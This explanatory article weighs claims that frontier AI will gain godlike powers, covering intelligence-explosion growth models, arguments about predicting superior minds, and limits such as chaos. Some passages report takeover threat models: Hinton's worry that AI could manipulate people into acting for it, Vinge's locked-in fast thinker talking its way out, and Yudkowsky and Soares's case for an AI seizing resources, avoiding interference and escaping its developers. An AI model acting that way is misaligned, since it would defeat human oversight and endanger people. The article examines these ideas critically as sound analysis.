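# Claims that frontier AI systems will have godlike powers: how they are made, what supports them and why they are hard to judge

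## What people mean by godlike AI

"Godlike AI" is an informal label for artificial intelligence so far beyond human ability that people could neither match nor foresee what it achieved. Some AI researchers, company leaders and investors expect such systems within years. Others doubt that anyone can build them, or think the idea comes more from religion than from engineering. The label has no technical definition, but the nearest established term is superintelligence, which means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Superintelligence is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Fortune (2025) described as a system as capable as an individual human at most such tasks.

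### The public claims

Ian Hogarth (2023) used the term "God-like AI" in an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, because he thought the abbreviation AGI understated what it stood for. Hogarth was an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and had put money into Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He used the term to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, needs no supervision to understand its surroundings and "can transform the world around it". He wrote that no such machine existed yet, but that it "could be a force beyond our control or understanding".

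In November of the same year Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the same newspaper that custom chatbots and an app store were only channels for OpenAI's one product, "intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky". Much of the interview, as it appears in Today in the Markets' *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build ‘superintelligence’*, concerns funding, chips and data, and the phrase reads more like a slogan than a forecast.

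Geoffrey Hinton is harder to suspect of exaggerating to sell a product. Hinton helped to found the field of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. "It really is godlike," Hinton said in the Associated Press story *AI Apocalypse?* (August 2025). The remark appears on its own, so it is unclear whether Hinton meant the systems that existed then or future ones.

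On 25 July 2026, Altman told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." That word has more than one meaning. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) took it to mean the threshold at which AI can improve itself. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, meant something more dramatic, an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, disputed Altman's claim before the end of July.

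Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, rejects this way of talking. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he told the *New York Times* in 2024. According to *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025), he added that, as a strong atheist, he does not believe in God and so does not believe in AGI. This is a weak argument, because religious belief has no bearing on whether a machine can outperform people. His objection to the religious tone has some force, though, and people who disagree with him about nearly everything else have made it too. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against uncontrolled AI because it might work too well, spoke to the Associated Press of "the pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". Disliking the religious language therefore reveals little about what someone expects of the technology.

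The people who use this language don't mean it literally either. Elon Musk has recounted that Google's co-founder Larry Page wanted "basically a digital god", but The Christian Post's *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'* shows that Musk was using the phrase to describe "digital super-intelligence". In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026), chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI researchers "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties, and that nobody Balwit has met thinks they are making something supernatural.

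"Superintelligence" is a more sober word than "godlike", but its meaning has become almost as unclear. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. Fortune pointed out that no superintelligent system existed at the time. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would officially call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", so the term may refer to an ordinary chatbot in an American government document. Merchant (2026) described the episode as a rebranding in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*.

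### Four readings of the claim

Behind the metaphor are at least four separate claims about what an AI system could do:

- It is better than the best human at every cognitive task.
- It can do things that no human can do.
- It can do nearly anything that the laws of physics allow.
- Humans cannot foresee what it will do.

Superiority to every human expert is the most modest of these and the easiest to test. *The Problem* (2024) discusses it on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

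Altman has made the stronger claim that AI will do what people cannot. In a January 2025 blog post, reported in Kumari's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligent tools could speed up discovery "well beyond what we are capable of doing on our own". Fourteen months earlier he had been more cautious. He told the *Financial Times* that Newton was not going to invent calculus just by reading about geometry and algebra, "and neither are our models", and that the biggest missing piece was whatever would let models produce knowledge new to humanity. Models can now produce such knowledge in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported. But doing something no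 human has done doesn't show that no human could do it, and mathematicians might have made the same progress with more time or more people.

Hardly anyone says explicitly that physics would be the only limit. Kurzweil comes close. Associated Press' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* reports his forecast that by 2045 humans, merged with AI, will be "a million times more powerful". The phrase doesn't specify what would increase, and processing speed can grow a millionfold without a millionfold growth in what anyone can do with it.

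People who call AI unpredictable can mean two different things. "No one knows what happens next," Altman said in a July 2025 interview reported in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025). That is ordinary ignorance, which more evidence could remedy. In *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, the commentator Jonathan Cook (2026) made a much stronger claim: "By definition, no one will have any idea what it can do." That does not follow from the definition. If a system solves problems better than any person, people will often be unable to work out its solutions in advance, but they may still know a good deal about the outcome. For example, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves.

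These claims are easy to run together, but a famous Go match shows why they should be kept separate. In 2017 Ke Jie, then world champion, lost to a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a remark that Hogarth quotes, Ke said the program had still played rather like a human the year before, but now "it became like a god of Go". The match was excellent evidence that a machine had passed the best human at one cognitive task. If machines went on to win just as clearly at every other cognitive task, the most modest reading would be fully true, but nobody would yet know how close the machines were to the best possible performance, or how much that performance would achieve. A contest with humans only measures how much better the machine is than they are. How much better than humans it is possible to be depends on the task. In noughts and crosses there is no room for improvement, because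 a careful player can always force a draw, however intelligent the opponent. In Go there is evidently a lot of room. The match gives no evidence of how much there is in curing cancer or persuading a hostile parliament.

### Capability, power and speed

The phrase "godlike powers" also blurs the difference between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task. Power is the ability to change the world, which also requires resources, access, time, and the cooperation or defeat of other people. For example, a model that designs a working cancer drug has shown a capability, but patients recover only after a factory has made the drug, doctors have tested it and a regulator has approved it.

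People can give a capable AI system some of the power it lacks by permitting it to act for them. In the November 2023 interview, Altman described plans for agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, which would execute code, make payments and send emails. Hinton worries that a capable enough system would not have to wait for permission, because it would have learned manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. He told a conference in 2023 that even if such systems cannot pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers", Courthouse News reported. In his argument, a capable system gains power by persuading people, so the argument's strength depends on how far anyone, however clever, can talk people into acting against their interests.

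How soon such AI will arrive is a separate question. Under the headline that AIs will be "much smarter than us, and soon", Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reported two of Hinton's beliefs, and a reader could accept one without the other. Even people who expect very powerful AI disagree about the pace of change. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045, with a sharp break in between. In a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", Altman expected gradual change, with new abilities becoming routine one after another. Capability and power may also arrive at different times. Axios observed that a very rapid advance inside the laboratories could take far longer to alter daily life, because companies would have to reorganise their work, governments build up expertise, and workers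 decide when to trust the systems.

Some sceptics question whether superintelligence can be built at all. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), Newport writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or even whether they are possible, and that larger language models alone will not be nearly enough. The first claim is a fair statement of what is unknown, but the claim about language models is a forecast, and it needs evidence as much as Altman's forecasts do.

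### How developers train and measure frontier models

Most of the evidence concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in two main stages.

In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of one). If it gave probability p to the piece that actually came next, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is one half, and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Over trillions of pieces, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help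 it predict the next piece.

The second stage is trial and reward, or reinforcement learning. *There's no I in AI* (2024), from CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, illustrates this with noughts and crosses. A program lists all 765 distinct boards, links each board to the boards that can follow it, and gives every link a weight of zero. It then plays random games against itself. After a win, it adds one to the weight of each link the winner used and subtracts one from the weight of each link the loser used. A draw changes nothing. After very many games, the weights show which moves are good. A frontier model cannot list every possible situation, so training adjusts its parameters instead, but the logic is similar. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

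This works best on tasks whose answers a computer can verify, such as proofs and code. It matters for the debate because the model doesn't need human examples. Models that only imitate human writing have some tendency to stay near the human level, but learning from a checker lets a model keep improving past it. This route is much harder to follow in areas such as diplomacy or long-range planning, where answers are hard to check.

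Both stages consume computing power, or compute, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. Hogarth put the growth in training compute at a factor of one hundred million over the ten years to 2023, which works out at more than sixfold every year. To find out what the extra compute buys, researchers use scaling laws, formulas that they fit to a series of smaller models. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

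where L is the model's average penalty on new text, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other five quantities from the data. With α at 0.3, for example, a model ten times larger has half the error in the term for size. E is the part of the error that no amount of scale removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

The formula gives a model's average error but not its skills. When the *Financial Times* asked about GPT-5, then still in development, Altman said that until OpenAI had trained the model, its new abilities were "a fun guessing game for us". Researchers measure skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Hogarth cites the American bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of candidates and GPT-4 in the top tenth. Such a test compares a model with people, but it contains only questions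 its human writers knew how to ask and grade, so even a perfect score is little evidence about whether the model has abilities beyond theirs.

### How people arrive at their predictions

Nobody has observed a godlike system, so every forecast of one relies on indirect methods. One method is to deduce what AI could do from the nature of intelligence or computers. In a passage from *Noema* magazine, quoted on a Claremont McKenna College blog, Hinton reasons that thousands of identical digital copies can study different datasets and share what they learn, so chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Brains cannot copy themselves, and his premise about digital copies is sound. But his conclusion is about how much a system can learn, and a further argument is needed to show what it could achieve with that learning. Deductions of this kind often add recursive self-improvement,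 in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn.

Others argue by analogy. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, describes the "gorilla problem". Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98 per cent of their genes, yet the gorillas' survival now depends on human choices. The analogy illustrates how a modest difference in minds can produce an enormous difference in power. But it is a single case, and it differs from that of AI because humans design and test AI systems and own the electricity supply, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans.

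Extrapolation projects a measured trend, such as the growth of compute, into the future. It is useful because it relies on numbers, but the trend may change, or the measured quantity may be a poor proxy for the one that matters.

Scenario writers tell a story step by step. In a 2021 lecture that Hogarth retells, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined the United Nations asking an AI system to make the oceans less acidic, provided that the by-products are non-toxic and harmless to fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The story shows clearly how a system could do exactly what people asked and still kill them. It includes no probability, and it assumes without argument that such a catalyst is chemically possible and that the system could get it into the sea.

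The last method is expert judgment, which usually combines all the others in proportions the expert could not state. At a London dinner in February 2023, Hogarth asked a prominent AI researcher how far away AGI was. The researcher replied, "It's possible from now onwards." Other estimates at the time ranged from a decade to half a century or more. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. When an open letter that spring called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Bengio signed it, LeCun mocked it, and Hinton took a position between the two.

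## Theoretical arguments that AI will gain powers humans cannot foresee

Most theoretical arguments for godlike AI go back to one paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would start a runaway process of improvement. Later writers argued that people could not foresee where this process would lead, and that the result would be powerful as well as intelligent.

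### Good's intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then reasoned as follows:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

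Good welcomed the prospect. He opened his paper, extracted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, by writing that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is reasonable. If people managed to design the machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it can probably improve on their work. The fourth step does not follow, because even an endless series of better machines need not produce an explosion. If the first redesign raises capability by 10 per cent, the next by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent, and so on, the improvements never stop, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Good also needed the premise that improvements come quickly enough, and stay large enough, for progress to speed up.

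### Why the argument depends on one ratio

If a measure of capability takes 12 months to double for the first time, its later growth depends on how long each doubling takes compared with the one before.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | First ten doublings | Tenth doubling alone | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 54 months | 1.6 months | 6 months |
| 1.0 | 120 months | 12 months | 120 months |
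| 1.1 | 191 months | 28 months | 496 months |

Ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024 in every row. At a ratio of 0.8, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 60 months and the curve becomes vertical. At 1.1, growth also never stops, but the second thousandfold increase takes 41 years. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, because the first two doublings take about 22 months at 0.8 and about 25 months at 1.1.

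Two opposing effects set the ratio. Better AI systems do more research, which shortens the next doubling, but the easiest discoveries go first, which lengthens it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research work. λ measures the return on extra work, so at λ = 1 twice as much work brings twice as much progress. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the last. The ratio of 0.8 in the table corresponds to a λ−β of about 0.32. Researchers usually report the quotient r = λ/β. Doublings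 get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues start from evidence that software improvements alone now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Using the average of Ho and Whitfill's results, they calculate that each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. On those figures, progress would reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation.

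That result assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. The estimates are also uncertain, and in two of the three fields the 90 per cent interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Computing power also grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress they attribute to research may have come from computing power instead, which would make r look too high. But most estimates ignore gains from the later stages of training and from better tools, which may make r look too low.

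In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that progress would keep accelerating after the initial boost from automation. A shortage of computing power could still prevent this. The limited data in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unknown whether they do.

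All these figures describe a future in which AI does the whole job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's partial automation already sustains itself. They calculate that, for this to happen, each one-point rise on a common index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect is 9 per cent and rising. So there is decent evidence that an intelligence explosion is possible, and some that it is getting closer, but Good was wrong to say "unquestionably".

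### Objections to the growth argument

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), disputes the premise that Good left out. He compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easy fish go first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved medicines per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.

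Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but β already represents this. An explosion can still happen as long as the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Better AI software produces more AI researchers, whereas a better drug does not produce more chemists, and human researchers take decades to raise and train. Thorstad replies that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, the acceleration compounds instead.

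Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticises two philosophers who tried to supply the missing premise. David Chalmers assumed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when hardly anyone had looked for ideas in the field. Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), suggested that AI might become easier to improve as it grew more intelligent. He cited the steady doubling of computer power under roughly constant effort, but that effort was far from constant.

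Bottlenecks are a stronger objection than the pond. If a job takes ten hours and one of those hours can't be shortened, speeding up the rest can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of AI development than with others, producing spurts of growth that end when the parts it helps less become the constraint. Training time is another limit. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot become vertical unless the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. A large training run can now last three months or more, whereas every doubling from the eighth onwards in the 0.8 row of the table takes less than three months. Progress might still be extremely fast, because one generation could bring several doublings, and Ord describes forms of growth that outrun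 any exponential without ever becoming vertical.

It is also unclear what is supposed to double. Thorstad observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in areas such as chess ratings and weather prediction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each 400-point lead in chess rating multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a rating that rises linearly represents odds that grow exponentially. But his underlying complaint is fair. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Many recent models avoid the problem by letting A stand for efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given computer can do. Ord points out that these models describe a "labour explosion", a rapid increase in the number of AI workers. They do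 not directly show whether any one of those workers becomes godlike.

The computer scientist Cal Newport objects instead that AI companies sidestep the question of how to build superintelligence by claiming that their models will work it out. He calls recursive self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with technical details. Good's paragraph fits that description because it contains no designs, and the growth equations don't specify any future inventions either. But a forecast can be sound without such details. People in the 1970s who correctly expected chips to keep improving could not have described how factories would make them thirty years later. Self-improvement is also no longer purely hypothetical. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with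 only high-level human supervision. Newport's criticism is strongest against anyone who takes the remaining inventions for granted.

### Whether anyone can predict a better mind

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people cannot know what would follow an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that animals adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the animals. Vinge concluded that the arrival of superhuman intelligence is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because they felt "an opaque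 wall across the future" whenever they tried to extrapolate.

The analogy supports the prediction of enormous change, but it doesn't show that every model of the world would fail at once. Physics and arithmetic would still apply, and Vinge himself predicted some features of the world after such a change. He expected superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to merge and copy parts of themselves.

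A narrower version of his claim is much easier to defend. A chess novice can't reliably predict a grandmaster's moves, because a novice who could would play those moves and be as strong as the grandmaster. The same reasoning applies to any skill where anyone who knows what the expert would do can do it too.

A chess novice who cannot predict a stronger player's moves can still predict the winner, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines why in *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. Yet he confidently expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport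 through an unfamiliar city, he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

This argument improves on Vinge's because it explains how somebody could consistently say that a superintelligence would do unforeseeable things and also that it would win. But predicting the outcome still requires knowledge. Yudkowsky says he has to know that the friend driving him wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. Kasparov also has a long record of victories, as a reader pointed out in the comments under the essay. Without knowing the goal and the record, we would have no basis for predicting the result.

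No superintelligence has a track record, so anyone who predicts that one would defeat humanity has to rely on other evidence, such as the record of earlier AI systems, which have beaten the best humans at one game after another. That record comes mostly from contests with fixed rules, plentiful practice and quick results. Skill also matters more in some activities than in others. Kasparov's skill at chess gives him no advantage at roulette. Before predicting that a superintelligence would win a war or an election, one would want to know how much the outcome depends on skill.

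An AI is also harder to predict in the wider world than on a chessboard. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a top chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over. The program can only make legal moves. An AI system that can write code, spend money and talk to people has no such short list of actions. It could surprise its opponents with a better move of a familiar kind, or with a kind of move they did not know existed.

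The other arguments used in place of a track record are more general. One is based on the differences between brains and computers, and another on what happened when humans became much more intelligent than related species.

### The room above human level

A human brain has to fit through a birth canal, runs on about 20 watts, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Software has none of these limits. Its owners can give it a bigger computer, run it faster and copy it in minutes. Machines can therefore exceed human intelligence unless it is the highest level any physical system can reach, which would be a remarkable coincidence. It is hard to dispute that machines could surpass us, but this argument leaves open by how much. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* rightly separates how much more capable than humans AI could become from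 how easily it could get there.

The effect of copying is the easiest to estimate. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. On tests of AI research lasting up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and a tenfold uncertainty in each direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as the best human researchers would cost no more to run than today's models. It does not account for the possibility that researchers would get in each other's way, or that no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius.

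Vinge argues that a mind could escape human control just by thinking faster than humans do. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year of thinking in about 30 seconds of the masters' time, and would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to release. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity" because the prisoner is only a fast human. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. He suspects that a thousand years of dog thoughts might never add up to one human insight.

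The weak kind may be enough to make the future unforeseeable. Nobody in 1926 could have described the technology of 2026, and ordinary humans produced all of it. If millions of AI researchers could do a century's work in a few years, people at the start of those years would be no better able to predict the outcome than people in 1926 were. In the summary of their paper, Davidson and Houlden give the illustrative example of AI researchers that think at 120 times human speed and so do a year's thinking in three days, though they have little confidence in the specific numbers.

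The writer Kevin Kelly disputes nearly all of this in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. In his view, belief in a coming superhuman AI depends on five assumptions for which there is no evidence:

- AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate.
- It will have a general-purpose intelligence like ours.
- Human intelligence can run on silicon.
- Intelligence has no limit.
- An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

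His denial of exponential progress is out of date on at least one measure, because the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. The argument about headroom requires only that the limit on intelligence be well above our own. It doesn't require intelligence to be unlimited or silicon minds to resemble human ones.

Kelly's argument against the fifth assumption is much better. He calls the assumption "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Curing cancer requires experiments on living cells, and nobody can speed up those cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A mind that thinks 120 times faster than a human would therefore spend most of a year-long medical trial waiting for it to finish.

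Thinkism is wrong about some fields but nearly right about others. Mathematicians don't need physical experiments, and programmers can test most code immediately. Kelly also accepts that AI would significantly speed up discovery, and a better scientist learns more from each experiment. Any godlike powers should therefore appear first in fields where thinking is the slow part. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this pattern by distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could grow explosively without broad ones doing so.

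### Chimpanzees and cognitive superpowers

The headroom argument concerns capability. To argue that greater capability would bring power, writers usually turn to evolution, as in the gorilla problem. The chimpanzee version adds that we could not foresee how AI would gain this power. Human brains have the same basic plan as chimpanzee brains and are about three times as large, yet they enabled humans to reach the Moon, which no chimpanzee could have foreseen. If AI surpasses us by a similar margin, the argument goes, we should expect it to gain a similar degree of power over us, by means we understand no better than chimpanzees understand rockets.

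Like the gorilla problem, the chimpanzee comparison rests on a single case, and it also leaves out how humans gained their power. For most of their history, people with brains like ours lived in small bands and hunted with stone tools. They gained power later, as language and then writing let each generation build on the work of the last. One human alone in a forest would not dominate the local chimpanzees. On this account, the decisive step was gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge, which humans have already done. A machine could accumulate knowledge much faster than we do, but the chimpanzee case gives no evidence that another such step exists. Humans are also better able than chimpanzees to understand a superior mind, because people can often check a proof or test a machine that they could never have invented.

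Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on a single scale. Squirrels, for example, remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. He expects AI systems to be "alien" rather than superior, and thinks that no single one will do everything better than we do. But to be dangerous or useful, an AI needs to be better than we are at the activities that bring power, and that doesn't depend on there being a single scale of intelligence. If Kelly is right that artificial minds will be alien, that is one more reason to expect them to surprise us.

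In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named six of those activities: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He called great superiority in any of them a cognitive "superpower", and argued that a system with the first could use it to acquire the others. The list replaces a vague idea of godlike power with abilities that people can study one at a time. But a superintelligence has all six more or less by definition, as Good's machine was a superb designer by definition, and this leaves open what it could achieve with each. For example, a superb hacker may get into almost any computer because software is full of undiscovered flaws, but a superb manipulator would still meet people who refuse to listen.

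Thorstad asks why we should attribute "impressive and godlike powers" to an agent merely because it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He notes that some recent arguments for catastrophe replace Bostrom's superpowers with more ordinary advantages, such as money, social influence and access to weapons. He answers that these would have to achieve something extraordinary, because even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not wipe out humanity. His reply is weaker against a system that could invent new weapons, but the argument for catastrophe would have to show that a system could do that.

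### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined most of these ideas in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline, they argue:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not design them piece by piece, so a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody chose.
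2. For almost any such goals, it would do better if it took the resources that people depend on and if nobody could interfere.
3. In a conflict with humanity it would win, by means that we cannot name in advance.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

The third premise, the claim about godlike powers, repeats Yudkowsky's chess argument, and the second premise fills a gap in that argument. We know that Kasparov wants to checkmate his opponent, but nobody knows what a future AI will want. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI's particular goal hardly matters, because resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any purpose, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence.

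Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how an AI could defeat humans by unknown means with the example of the Aztecs, who met Spanish invaders carrying weapons they had no reason to think possible. The example shows that a side can lose to something it did not know was possible, but it is weaker evidence that the cleverer or better-equipped side is bound to win. The Spanish had tens of thousands of local allies and were helped by a smallpox epidemic, and without these their guns would probably not have been enough. The book also tells a detailed story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its developers and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possible course of events and expect the real one to be different.

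It is unfair to demand, as critics often do, that people who predict an AI would defeat humans say exactly how, just as it would be unfair to ask a novice who expects Kasparov to win to name the winning move. It is fair to ask why they are so confident of the result, and here the ratio of successive doubling times in Good's argument matters again. If each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, people will live for years alongside systems somewhat better than they are at hacking, persuasion or research. They will see which contests those systems win and have time to prepare for stronger ones. If the doublings get shorter quickly enough, the first serious contest could be against a system far more capable than any that people had tested, with no earlier contests to learn from.

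## Theoretical arguments that intelligence has limits

In some tasks, more intelligence eventually stops improving results, although arguments for godlike AI usually assume the improvement continues. Some systems are so sensitive to small differences in their starting conditions that nobody can predict them far ahead, and some problems need more computing than anyone could ever supply. Much useful work has to wait for experiments, materials or other people. Another argument, specific to language models, is that a system trained on human writing can learn to do only the kinds of things humans can do.

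### Chaos

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the exact state of the universe and could therefore calculate its whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, explain why no real mind could do this. They assume a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics. It would still have to measure the world to predict it, and no measurement is exact. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless.

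The time this takes is the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error at which the forecast is still useful, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Because precision appears inside a logarithm, even enormous improvements in measurement extend the forecast only a little further into the future.

For example, suppose that errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If the first measurement is 100 times more precise than the forecast needs to be, the horizon is about 13 days. Making that measurement a thousand times more precise allows about ten more doublings, which extends the horizon by about 20 days. To forecast a year ahead, the forecaster would need a measurement about 10^53 times more precise than the original.

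Some systems can be predicted only seconds ahead. If each bounce of a pinball multiplies the error in its predicted path by five, an error the width of an atom grows to ten centimetres in about 13 bounces. Better instruments would hardly help, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing both the ball's position and its speed exactly.

The limit for weather is less certain. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz put the limit for useful forecasts at roughly two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful "hindcasts", or forecasts of past weather, at least 33 days ahead, made by using an AI weather model to adjust the starting conditions. Forecasters can't use this method on future weather, because it relies on knowing what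 happened afterwards. The adjusted conditions also helped a second model less than the first, so some of the adjustments were probably compensating for the first model's faults. The result suggests that the limit is longer than two weeks, but it doesn't show that there is no limit.

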